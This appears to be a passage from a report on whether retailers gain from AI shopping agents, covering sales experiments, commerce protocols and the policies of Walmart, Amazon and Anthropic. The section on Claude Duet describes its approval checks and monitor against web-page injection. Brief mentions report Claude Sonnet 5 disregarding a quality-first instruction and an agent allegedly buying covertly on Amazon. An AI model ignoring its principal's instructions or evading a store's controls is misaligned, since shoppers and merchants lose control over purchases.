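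A much larger data set comes from Ctrip, China's biggest online travel platform. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 31 million Ctrip users, 6% of whom had tried the platform's assistant. They divided each person's activity into shopping journeys, treating a long pause as the end of a journey.

| Average per journey | With a chat | Without a chat |
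|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Length | 104 hours | 34 hours |
| Login sessions | 14.2 | 4.2 |
| Hotel searches | 52.9 | 8.8 |

Journeys with a chat produced about 61% more orders than those without one, close to Amazon's figure. They also lasted three times as long and included six times as many hotel searches. These customers were already putting in much more effort, so the assistant probably did not cause all of the extra orders.

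People who had ever tried the assistant placed 4.0 orders each over about nine weeks, compared with 2.5 for those who hadn't. But only about a tenth of those who had tried it had a recorded chat in that period, so the chats can hardly explain most of the difference. Yan and colleagues warn against reading their results as cause and effect, partly because people who use the app more also see the assistant's button more often.

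Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025 that Rufus would bring in over $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales, meaning sales that would not have happened otherwise. Smith (2025) reports in *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective* that the estimate is based on purchases made within seven days after a conversation. The trade publication PPC Land later reported nearly $12 billion for 2025, or about $40 for each of 300 million users.

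A seven-day window includes people who think about a purchase before making it, but also people who would have bought anyway. Amazon may subtract an estimate of those sales, and it has enough traffic to run a proper experiment. But neither account explains how it does this, so the $12 billion is hard to assess.

### Seven experiments at one retail platform

Random assignment solves the selection problem because, on average, it puts the same mix of determined buyers and browsers in the groups with and without the assistant. Any lasting difference between the groups then comes from the assistant. The best published set of such experiments is in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which studied seven uses of generative AI at a large cross-border retail platform between September 2023 and June 2024. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two were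 consultants to it.

They had detailed sales data for five of the seven. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

| Use of generative AI | What the control group got | Sample | Sales | Conversion rate | Cart value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A notice that no service was available | 44,614 customers | +16.3% | +21.7% | −4.5%* |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | 1.8 million customers | +2.9% | +1.2% | +1.5%* |
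| Writing product descriptions | The existing descriptions, if any | 4.8 million customers | +2.1% | +1.3% | +0.8%* |
| Writing marketing messages for phones | Standard messages by staff | 13.7 million customers | +1.6%* | +3.0% | −1.3%* |
| Rewriting titles for Google advertisements | The sellers' titles | 1.2 million products | −4.5%* | −2.3%* | −2.3%* |

For the other two, the platform gave only its own results and did not say whether they were statistically significant. AI agents helped sellers win disputes over card payments 15% more often than the existing process did, and live translation for customer-service staff raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%.

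The chatbot is the closest of the seven to a shopping agent. Everyone in that experiment had asked a question before deciding whether to buy, so the two groups were equally interested in buying. The published results imply that about 6.0% of the control group made a purchase, compared with 7.4% of those who got the chatbot. That increase is valuable, but about a third the size of the one in Anthropic's announcement.

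The "Bigger baskets" promise on Anthropic's sales page has less support than its other promise. None of the five experiments found a clear change in cart value. For the chatbot, the published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −12% to +3% for that change, far below a 35% rise. The extra sales came from more people buying. The blueprint's agent could well raise cart values, though, because it can put together a tent, sleeping bags and a stove in one go, whereas the 2023 chatbot answered questions.

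Customers don't seem to have regretted the additional purchases. Fang and colleagues followed returns for a year and found no rise in any of the four experiments with return data. Returns fell by 3.9% for the product descriptions and 11.4% for the marketing messages. Low return rates are only partial evidence that customers were satisfied, because they may not bother to send a cheap item back across a border.

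Customers with less experience of the platform gained most. The product descriptions showed a similar pattern. English-language products with fewer than 50 words of existing text sold 6.5% more after the AI added to it, while those with longer text showed no significant gain. A retailer with poor descriptions could therefore get part of the benefit without building an agent.

### How far the chatbot result carries over

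The 16.3% figure depends heavily on what the control group received. When those customers asked a question, they got an automatic notice that nobody was available, which may have put some of them off. Fang and colleagues ran further comparisons to check this.

| Service | Compared with | Difference in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | No service | +16.3% |
| Chatbot, with human staff for difficult questions | No service | +25% |
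| Chatbot, with human staff for difficult questions | Human staff alone | +11.5% |

The last result is only weakly significant. The chatbot alone also performed about as well as human staff, so most of the gain may come from answering the customer at all. A store that already answers questions quickly should therefore expect a gain of less than 16%, and perhaps little extra from a chatbot unless the store also keeps people available for the hard cases.

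Other differences make the result hard to apply to an agent built today. The 2023 models were far weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and couldn't do much of what the blueprint's agent does, so the effect might now be larger. But the platform sold across borders in about 20 languages, where customers have unusual trouble finding and understanding products. An American shopping for a tent on an American site has fewer such problems for an agent to solve. The platform's managers also chose the seven uses because they looked promising.

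Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses with positive results added $4.63 to $5.18 in sales per consumer per year. The estimate assumes the effects add up and last all year, and it measures sales, not profit. The chatbot's share was 27 cents per customer in the experiment, which leaves about 5 cents at a 20% profit margin. That is less than the 7 cents a camping conversation on Sonnet 5.5 was estimated earlier to cost. The platform's orders averaged only about $27 in that experiment, and a store selling $240 tents would have more room to cover the cost.

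### Newer trials at JD.com and on 100 websites

*CogSearch* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial on 10% of live traffic at JD.com, the researchers' employer. One group could open an AI search assistant that compared products and gave reasons for its recommendations, while the other had only the ordinary search. The first group's conversion rate was 0.41% higher. At a store where 5% of visitors buy, an increase of that size would raise the share to 5.02%.

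The result is much smaller than 60%, partly because it covers everyone who could have used the assistant, including the many who presumably never opened it. The comparison has to include them to stay random. The overall effect is also the figure that matters to the business, since a large effect on a few customers adds little to total sales.

Zhai and colleagues report that conversion rose by over 30% for "decision-heavy" requests, such as choosing a gift or comparing functions. This fits the idea that an assistant helps most with difficult choices, but the comparison is less reliable than the overall one. The assistant made long queries 25% more common, so the people who made decision-heavy requests in the two groups may no longer have been alike. If the 30% figure is right and the increase on these requests accounts for the whole gain, they led to only about 1.4% of orders before the assistant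 was introduced.

*Selling in the Wild* reports the largest recent trial. Between May and September 2026, it randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to different versions of each site. Some visitors got no agent. Others got Javo, a model trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, or an agent that had the same screens, tools and rules but ran on OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2. On 20 sites, some visitors were offered the site's own staff instead.

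Compared with no agent, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%) and conversion by 8.0%. The two increases are so close that the average order can't have grown much, which agrees with Fang and colleagues. Returns and complaints didn't rise. Among visitors who started a chat, Javo sold about as well as the human staff and cost 6 cents per conversation, compared with $3.40 for staff.

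The result for GPT-5.2 is more relevant to the blueprint, which also gives a general-purpose model a store's tools and instructions. The study doesn't compare that agent with having no agent, but its other results allow an estimate. If revenue per visitor is 100 without an agent, it is 110 with Javo. Javo's revenue was also 16.9% higher than the GPT-5.2 agent's, so the GPT-5.2 agent's would be 110/1.169, or about 94. The margins of error are wide enough that the true effect could be zero. Even so, an agent on a general-purpose model apparently did no better than no agent, and the study doesn't explain why.

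All these numbers warrant caution. The study's only author runs the company that sells Javo, and he does not claim that anyone independent reviewed the statistics. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The two AI agents looked identical until a visitor wrote something, so any difference between them had to come from the 8% of visitors who did. Those visitors bought 21.6% more often with Javo. If their orders were no larger with Javo, they would need to have brought in 78% of all revenue to produce the 16.9% overall difference. Either the websites were very unusual, or Javo also greatly increased the size of these visitors' orders.

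Customers' attitudes to AI may also matter. *Selling in the Wild* cites a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues on loan renewals, in which chatbots sold as well as proficient staff when customers didn't know they were talking to a machine. Telling customers at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Javo's greeting said that it was an AI, so its reported gains already include any such loss. People are also far more used to talking to AI now than in 2019.

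### The 2026 holiday season

The first sales data from the season after the blueprint's launch cover visitors who arrived from AI services, as did Adobe's earlier 60% figure. The table compares these visitors with all others, using data from Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) and the September figures Sugue (2026) reported in *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites*.

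| Period | Conversion rate | Revenue per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Monday 2025 | +17% | +35% |
| September 2026 | +90% | +83% |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | +72% | +103% |

Visits from AI services on Cyber Monday also rose by 91% in a year. These visitors chose to ask an AI service and then to click, often after it had helped them pick a product, so they resemble the determined buyers in the earlier example. The gap in conversion more than quadrupled between the two Cyber Mondays, possibly because AI services have become better at matching people with products, or because different people now use them.

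Adobe's comparison group also contains many people who had taken an AI's advice. In *Straight to the Product* (2026), Iannelli and Ai of the company Scrunch AI linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later visits to twenty large retailers. After an assistant had recommended a store or one of its products, 89% of visits to that store showed no sign of having come through the assistant's link, and over half followed a web search. Adobe would count most of these as ordinary traffic. The 72% is therefore closer to a comparison of people who clicked an AI's link with everyone else, and it could overstate or understate the value of the advice. Iannelli and Ai couldn't determine which, because they couldn't see purchases.

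A retailer can't tell from these figures whether to add its own agent. A shopper who arrives from ChatGPT with a tent already in mind may need that agent less than a shopper who arrives undecided.

### How a retailer could measure its own agent

A retailer can avoid most of these problems by showing the agent's button to a random half of its visitors and comparing total revenue per visitor in the two halves. The comparison should include visitors who never open the chat, because excluding them reintroduces the selection effect. The retailer should also subtract returns and running costs, and run the test long enough to see whether customers come back, because same-day sales figures don't distinguish pressured purchases from others.

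The main difficulty is the number of visitors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change, each half needs roughly

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

visitors, where p is the usual conversion rate and d is the change in that rate. If 3% of visitors normally buy, detecting a 5% improvement, from 3% to 3.15%, takes about 207,000 visitors in each half. An improvement as small as JD.com's would take about 31 million. Revenue varies more than conversion, so measuring it precisely takes more visitors still.

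A small store can get a clearer answer by randomising only the people who ask for help, as Fang and colleagues did. If 6% of them normally buy and the agent raises that by a fifth, the test needs about 6,300 people in each group. If the control group gets a notice that nobody is available instead of the store's usual service, the test will mostly measure the sales lost by ignoring customers.

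## A store's own agent and assistants that shop across stores

A customer who wants a tent can ask a store's own agent, ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini, or send a personal agent to visit stores and place the order. The blueprint is for building only the first. The three differ in who sees the customer's data, who ranks the products and who takes payment.

| | Agent inside one store | General assistant | Personal agent |
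|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | An agent built from the blueprint, Walmart's Sparky | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude with shopping apps connected | Claude Duet, Meta's Muse |
| Who sees the customer's data | The retailer sees the conversation and past orders | The assistant's company sees the conversation, and the retailer sees the order | The agent's company sees the conversation and any connected apps, and the retailer sees the visit and the order |
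| Who ranks the products | The retailer's search engine, then the agent | The assistant, across many stores | The agent, from what each store shows it |
| Who takes payment | The retailer's checkout | Usually the retailer, on its own site or through the assistant | The retailer's checkout, which the agent uses on the customer's behalf |

When a customer buys through an assistant that shops across stores, the retailer still charges the card in most cases. But it can lose access to the conversation, including why a customer buying a tent turned down two others. It also loses control of the ranking, so its tent appears beside a rival's.

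The two categories overlap. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Turns Claude Into a Front Door for Daily Apps* reports that users can connect Claude to services including Instacart, Uber Eats, Booking.com and StubHub. In these cases Claude is the general assistant, but a company such as Instacart still supplies the products and prices.

### One tent, two protocols

A protocol is a shared set of rules for messages between programs. It lets each company build its own side once, so linking five assistants to 1,000 stores takes 1,005 builds instead of 5,000 separate connections.

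OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. In its original form, a purchase in ChatGPT went like this:

1. The store sends OpenAI a product feed, which is a regularly updated file of titles, prices, stock and pictures.
2. A user asks for a family tent. ChatGPT ranks the matching products and shows some of them with a buy button.
3. The user presses the button. ChatGPT asks the store's server to open a checkout session for that tent, and the server replies with the price, tax, delivery options and total.
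4. The user picks a delivery option and confirms. A payment company issues a code that stands in for the card number and works only at that store, for a limited time and up to a set amount.
5. ChatGPT passes the code to the store. The store accepts the order, charges the card through its own payment processor and ships the tent.

Google and Shopify developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with Etsy, Target, Walmart and Wayfair, and Google announced it in January 2026. The same purchase begins on the store's side:

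1. The store publishes a profile on its own website that lists what its systems can do, such as checkout, discounts and order tracking, and which payment methods it accepts.
2. The user's assistant reads the profile and works out which functions both sides support.
3. The assistant opens a checkout session. The store's server returns the priced cart with a status, which tells the assistant whether the order is ready, needs more information or needs the customer in person.
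4. If the tent is bulky and the customer has to choose a delivery slot, the server returns a link to the store's own checkout, with the cart already filled.
5. Otherwise the customer approves the order, a wallet such as Google Pay supplies the payment details in protected form, and the store charges the card.
6. The store sends updates on the delivery back to the assistant.

Under both protocols the store calculates the total and remains the legal seller, so it also handles returns. The handover in UCP's fourth step resembles the blueprint's checkout handoff, except that the customer arrives from someone else's app.

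Supporting an outside assistant takes much of the same work as building a store's own agent, because both need current prices, stock and delivery terms. Shopify's version of the blueprint already gets its catalogue through a shared protocol. But an outside assistant that completes purchases also needs a function for placing orders, which the blueprint deliberately keeps from the store's own agent. A retailer that supports both should put that function where its own agent can't call it.

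### OpenAI's checkout inside ChatGPT

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout along with ACP. American users could buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, and OpenAI said more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. Sellers paid a fee on each completed purchase.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that the first version had not been flexible enough. Merchants would use their own checkouts, and OpenAI would concentrate on helping people find and compare products. OpenAI kept ACP and extended it to product discovery.

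Walmart had given one reason for the change. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, told Wired that month that products sold inside ChatGPT converted at about a third of the rate of products that customers had to click through to Walmart's site to buy. The two sets of products differed, which may explain some of the threefold gap but probably not all of it. Customers may have wanted to see their usual cart, their saved address or the rest of an order before paying.

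Checkout was still the difficult part a few months later. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude can now order groceries for you*, gave both assistants an Instacart order in June. Both put together the right groceries, but they differed at checkout.

This history is a good reason for a retailer to keep its own checkout, but a weaker reason to build an agent, because a customer who has already chosen a tent in ChatGPT may need only a working product page.

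### Anthropic's "intelligence layer" and Claude Duet

On its sales page, Anthropic tells retailers that it doesn't want to compete with them. It calls Claude "your intelligence layer, not a storefront or checkout" and says it isn't interested in owning catalogues, supply chains or delivery. It also promotes a retailer's own agent as a way for shoppers to buy "without going to a marketplace or third-party assistant".

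Seven weeks after the blueprint, Anthropic released Claude Duet, a third-party assistant. *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes it as an agent for professionals and small business owners. It runs on Claude Opus 5.5, sends a brief each morning on what needs attention, and keeps working on tasks when the user is away. Anthropic's examples are office work, such as scheduling meetings, building dashboards and preparing sales forecasts. The preview opened on 21 October 2026 with a waitlist for American subscribers on two paid plans. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list no wider release up to 12 November.

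Duet can nevertheless buy things, and Anthropic describes how it pays more fully than how it chooses. Its rules, as reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, imply roughly this course for a purchase:

1. Duet opens the store's website in a browser that runs on a cloud computer, not on the user's own device.
2. If the store requires a login, the user types the password into a form in the Claude app. The form encrypts it and sends it straight to the cloud browser, so the model never receives it.
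3. Before paying, Duet has to ask. The request shows the proposed action, where it will take place and its content.
4. An automated check, separate from the model doing the task, assesses whether the payment matches what the user wanted.
5. The user approves or refuses. Nothing the model reads on a web page can answer the request.

Every payment needs approval, including those in background routines. Some actions, such as trading securities and moving money between bank accounts, are prohibited even with approval. Duet also has instructions never to share a full card number, even if the user asks. It would therefore presumably pay with a card the customer has saved at the store, which would make it easier to use at shops where the customer has an account.

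The design resembles the blueprint's merchant agent, which also handles approval outside the conversation. It has the same weakness, which Anthropic warns about: "too many requests teach people to tap through them". Duet's users are at a further disadvantage because they can't yet watch or take over its browser, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026). If Duet has picked the two-person tent instead of the four-person one, the approval request is the customer's last chance to notice.

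Whether Duet is consistent with Anthropic's promise to retailers depends on how one reads the promise. There is no contradiction if the promise is taken literally, because Duet has no catalogue or checkout and buys from stores. Shopifreaks expressed doubts about the promise in the headline of *Anthropic launches two commerce agents while insisting it isn't moving into commerce* (2026), just over six weeks before Anthropic released Duet.

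The promise "Your relationships stay yours" holds for agents that retailers build, but it is harder to reconcile with Duet. A customer who uses Duet to shop for a tent talks to Anthropic's agent and never to the store's. Anthropic's agent may also know about the camping trip from the customer's email. Anthropic then sells to both retailers and shoppers, much as a card network does. That is a respectable business, but retailers usually want to know such a network's rules before they join.

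The conflict is small now because Duet is a limited preview aimed at office work. It would grow if Anthropic offered Duet to everyone as a way to shop. Before then, a retailer could reasonably ask Anthropic how Duet selects the stores it visits and whether stores that pay for Claude get any preference.

### Walmart lets outside agents in

On the day Anthropic released Duet, Walmart announced Agent Profiles, which it plans to launch within a month. The Straits Times reported that customers will be able to register each AI assistant as a separate profile in their Walmart account. They can require approval for every purchase or let the assistant buy on its own up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, and they can delete the profile at any time. Walmart compares this to adding an authorised user to a credit card.

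The first argument for this policy is that it helps Walmart keep customers who shop through agents. Muse, Meta's personal agent, had more than 10 million downloads within weeks of its release in September, by Sensor Tower's analysis. If someone asks Muse to buy a $180 tent and Walmart blocks it, Muse will buy the tent from another store. Walmart also competes largely on price and delivery, which an agent can compare easily, so it has less to fear from comparison than a store that depends on attractive displays.

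An agent that logs in with the customer's password looks to the store like either the customer or someone who stole the password. Registering the agent with a profile lets Walmart tell the agent's orders from the customer's own, and lets the customer cancel the agent's access without changing a password.

Customers will need to know whether a spending limit covers an order, a day or a month. If a $100 limit applies to each order, an agent that places five orders can spend $500. Checking each request for stoves instead of the resulting cart has the same flaw. The option to set a limit would change little for Duet's users, since Duet has to ask before every payment anyway.

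Walmart's own assistant, Sparky, is still useful even though Walmart also admits Muse, an outside assistant. Some customers will shop for themselves and have questions about products such as tents, while others will send an agent with a list.

### Amazon keeps them out

Amazon blocked Muse in September, and users saw a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon has also restricted agents from Google and OpenAI. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, alleging that Perplexity used its Comet browser to covertly make purchases on Amazon. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as that customer. A federal judge in California sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to stop, but an appeals court soon put that order on hold.

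Amazon's position partly reflects fear of competition, but Amazon also has real arguments for it. A store has to tell legitimate visitors from fraudsters, and an agent that disguises itself as an ordinary browser makes this harder. If the agent orders the wrong tent, the customer will complain to Amazon, which then pays for the return. Amazon also earns billions of dollars a quarter from advertising, and brands won't pay to show sponsored tents to software that ignores them.

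Amazon can also turn away shopping agents at little risk. Many of its customers have a membership, a saved address and a habit of looking there first, so if Amazon blocks their agent, they may open the Amazon app themselves.

Amazon's own conduct weakens the argument from principle. Its Buy for Me feature uses an agent to buy from other companies' websites. In January 2026, some independent sellers complained that Amazon had listed their products through the feature without asking them. Amazon lets businesses opt out, but it expects other companies' agents to get permission first.

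*Amazon offers AI agent tech to other retailers* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports that Amazon began offering assistant technology to other retailers through its cloud business in June 2026. The technology is meant to help retailers launch assistants faster, and the first to use it was the fashion brand Kate Spade. The offer is consistent with the ban, because in both cases Amazon is betting that people will shop with a store's own assistant rather than one that shops across stores, and it earns money from other retailers if the bet is right.

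Amazon's assistant competes with the blueprint. Buying it could leave a retailer with less code to maintain, but Amazon is also a competitor, so the contract would have to keep the retailer's conversations and sales data away from Amazon's own store. A retailer that copies the blueprint has more control but also more work, and may still run its agent on Amazon's cloud.

### What an outside order is worth to a smaller store

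Smaller retailers mostly want to keep their customers, and software companies have readily agreed with them. Salesforce predicts that AI platforms will greatly influence which stores people visit, but that people will buy mainly through retailers' own websites, apps and messaging channels. It therefore wants every brand to have its own shopping agent. Salesforce has a commercial interest in this view because it sells such agents, but OpenAI's retreat from Instant Checkout supports its prediction.

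The best version of the argument for a store's own agent is that the store learns from the conversations. Suppose thirty customers in a month tell a camping shop's agent that they like a tent but it's too heavy to carry. The shop can then order a lighter one. If those conversations take place in ChatGPT, the shop sees neither the conversations nor the lost sales. The store's agent can also suggest a groundsheet or remember the customer next year.

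Shopify, by contrast, said in its statement for Anthropic's launch announcement that it wants its merchants to be "everywhere customers are shopping". An outside assistant may bring a little-known shop customers who would otherwise never have found it.

A simple calculation shows when the outside order is worth having. Let m be the store's profit on the order, f the cost of the channel, such as a fee, and s the share of these orders that the store would have won anyway if it had refused the agent. Let b be the profit on extras that those existing customers would have bought on the store's own site. The average gain per order is

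(1 − s)m − f − sb.

For example, a store might make $48 in profit on a $240 tent, before paying a channel cost of $4.80 when an outside assistant makes the sale. If nobody buys extras, the store gains as long as fewer than 90% of the assistant's buyers would have bought the tent directly from the store anyway. If those customers would also have added a stove and some fuel worth $15 in profit, their share has to be below about 69%.

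An unknown camping shop probably has a low s, so it should let the agents in. Amazon's s may be very high, and its b includes advertising, so a ban can make sense for Amazon and still be a mistake for almost every retailer that copies it. Few retailers know their s, but they could estimate it by admitting outside agents for only some products, then comparing total sales of the two groups, including sales on their own site.

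A small store with one conversation every twenty minutes might first make its product data accurate, which helps both its own website and every outside assistant and costs less than an agent. It could build an agent later, or use a ready-made one from its software supplier.

### How agents choose products

Outside agents choose differently from people and from one another. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store and had several models shop in it. They randomly varied the products' position, price, rating and labels to measure how each change affected a product's chance of being picked.

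The models mostly favored lower prices and better ratings, though how much these affected their choices varied. They also strongly favored certain positions on the page, which differed from model to model. A "sponsored" label made a product less likely to sell, while an endorsement from the store made it more likely. In some cases, a product got a much larger share of sales after another AI made small changes to its description.

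A store could rewrite its product descriptions to suit one model and lose the gain when the model's maker releases the next version. Some of the gains also have little to do with the product's quality. A store's own agent avoids part of the problem, because the retailer picks the model and can run its evals before changing it. When an outside agent's model changes, the retailer finds out the effect afterwards from its sales figures.

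*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first reasonable offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering a better product did. Showing the customers' agents more options did not reliably help and often made their choices worse.

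Both studies used models from 2025. I expect the crudest biases, such as favoring products in a certain position on the page, have weakened since then, but they may not have disappeared. In the simulated market described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 bought the cheaper of two qualifying products even though its instructions put quality first.

Many stores are also hard for an agent to use, whichever model it runs on. Some block all automated visitors. Others put sizes or delivery terms in pictures, or show the real price only after a customer chooses an option. A missing currency or a colour that can't be searched can make a store's own agent report that nothing is for sale, and can also hide the store's products from outside assistants. A retailer can test for these problems by asking three or four assistants for something it sells and checking whether the price and stock in their answers are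 correct.

### Project Deal, with agents on both sides

If Duet visits a store that has its own agent, the two may one day talk to each other. Anthropic tried something similar in Project Deal, a marketplace for its San Francisco employees. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had a $100 budget. Agents acting for the employees then posted offers and bargained on Slack without checking back with them. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

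Anthropic also ran versions in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average, and got prices that were a few dollars better on items that mostly sold for less than $20. People with Haiku didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals about as fair as the others did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference.

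The participants were colleagues trading things like used bikes, with little at stake, so the gaps might be larger or smaller among strangers. The finding about fairness is more worrying, because a customer who pays $15 too much through a weak agent sees no reason to complain, just like the family with the $240 tent.

Most shops have fixed prices, which leaves much less to bargain over. The blueprint's shopping agent can't change a price, so even a capable outside agent couldn't talk it down as employees did with the shopkeeper in Project Vend. The outside agent could still press for a refund or better return terms if the retailer had given its own agent any discretion over them. Where prices are negotiable, as with used goods or large business orders, a retailer that uses its cheapest model to save a few cents per conversation could lose far more on the price. Retailers that negotiate should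 set the lowest acceptable price in code and test their agents against the strongest buyer they can find.
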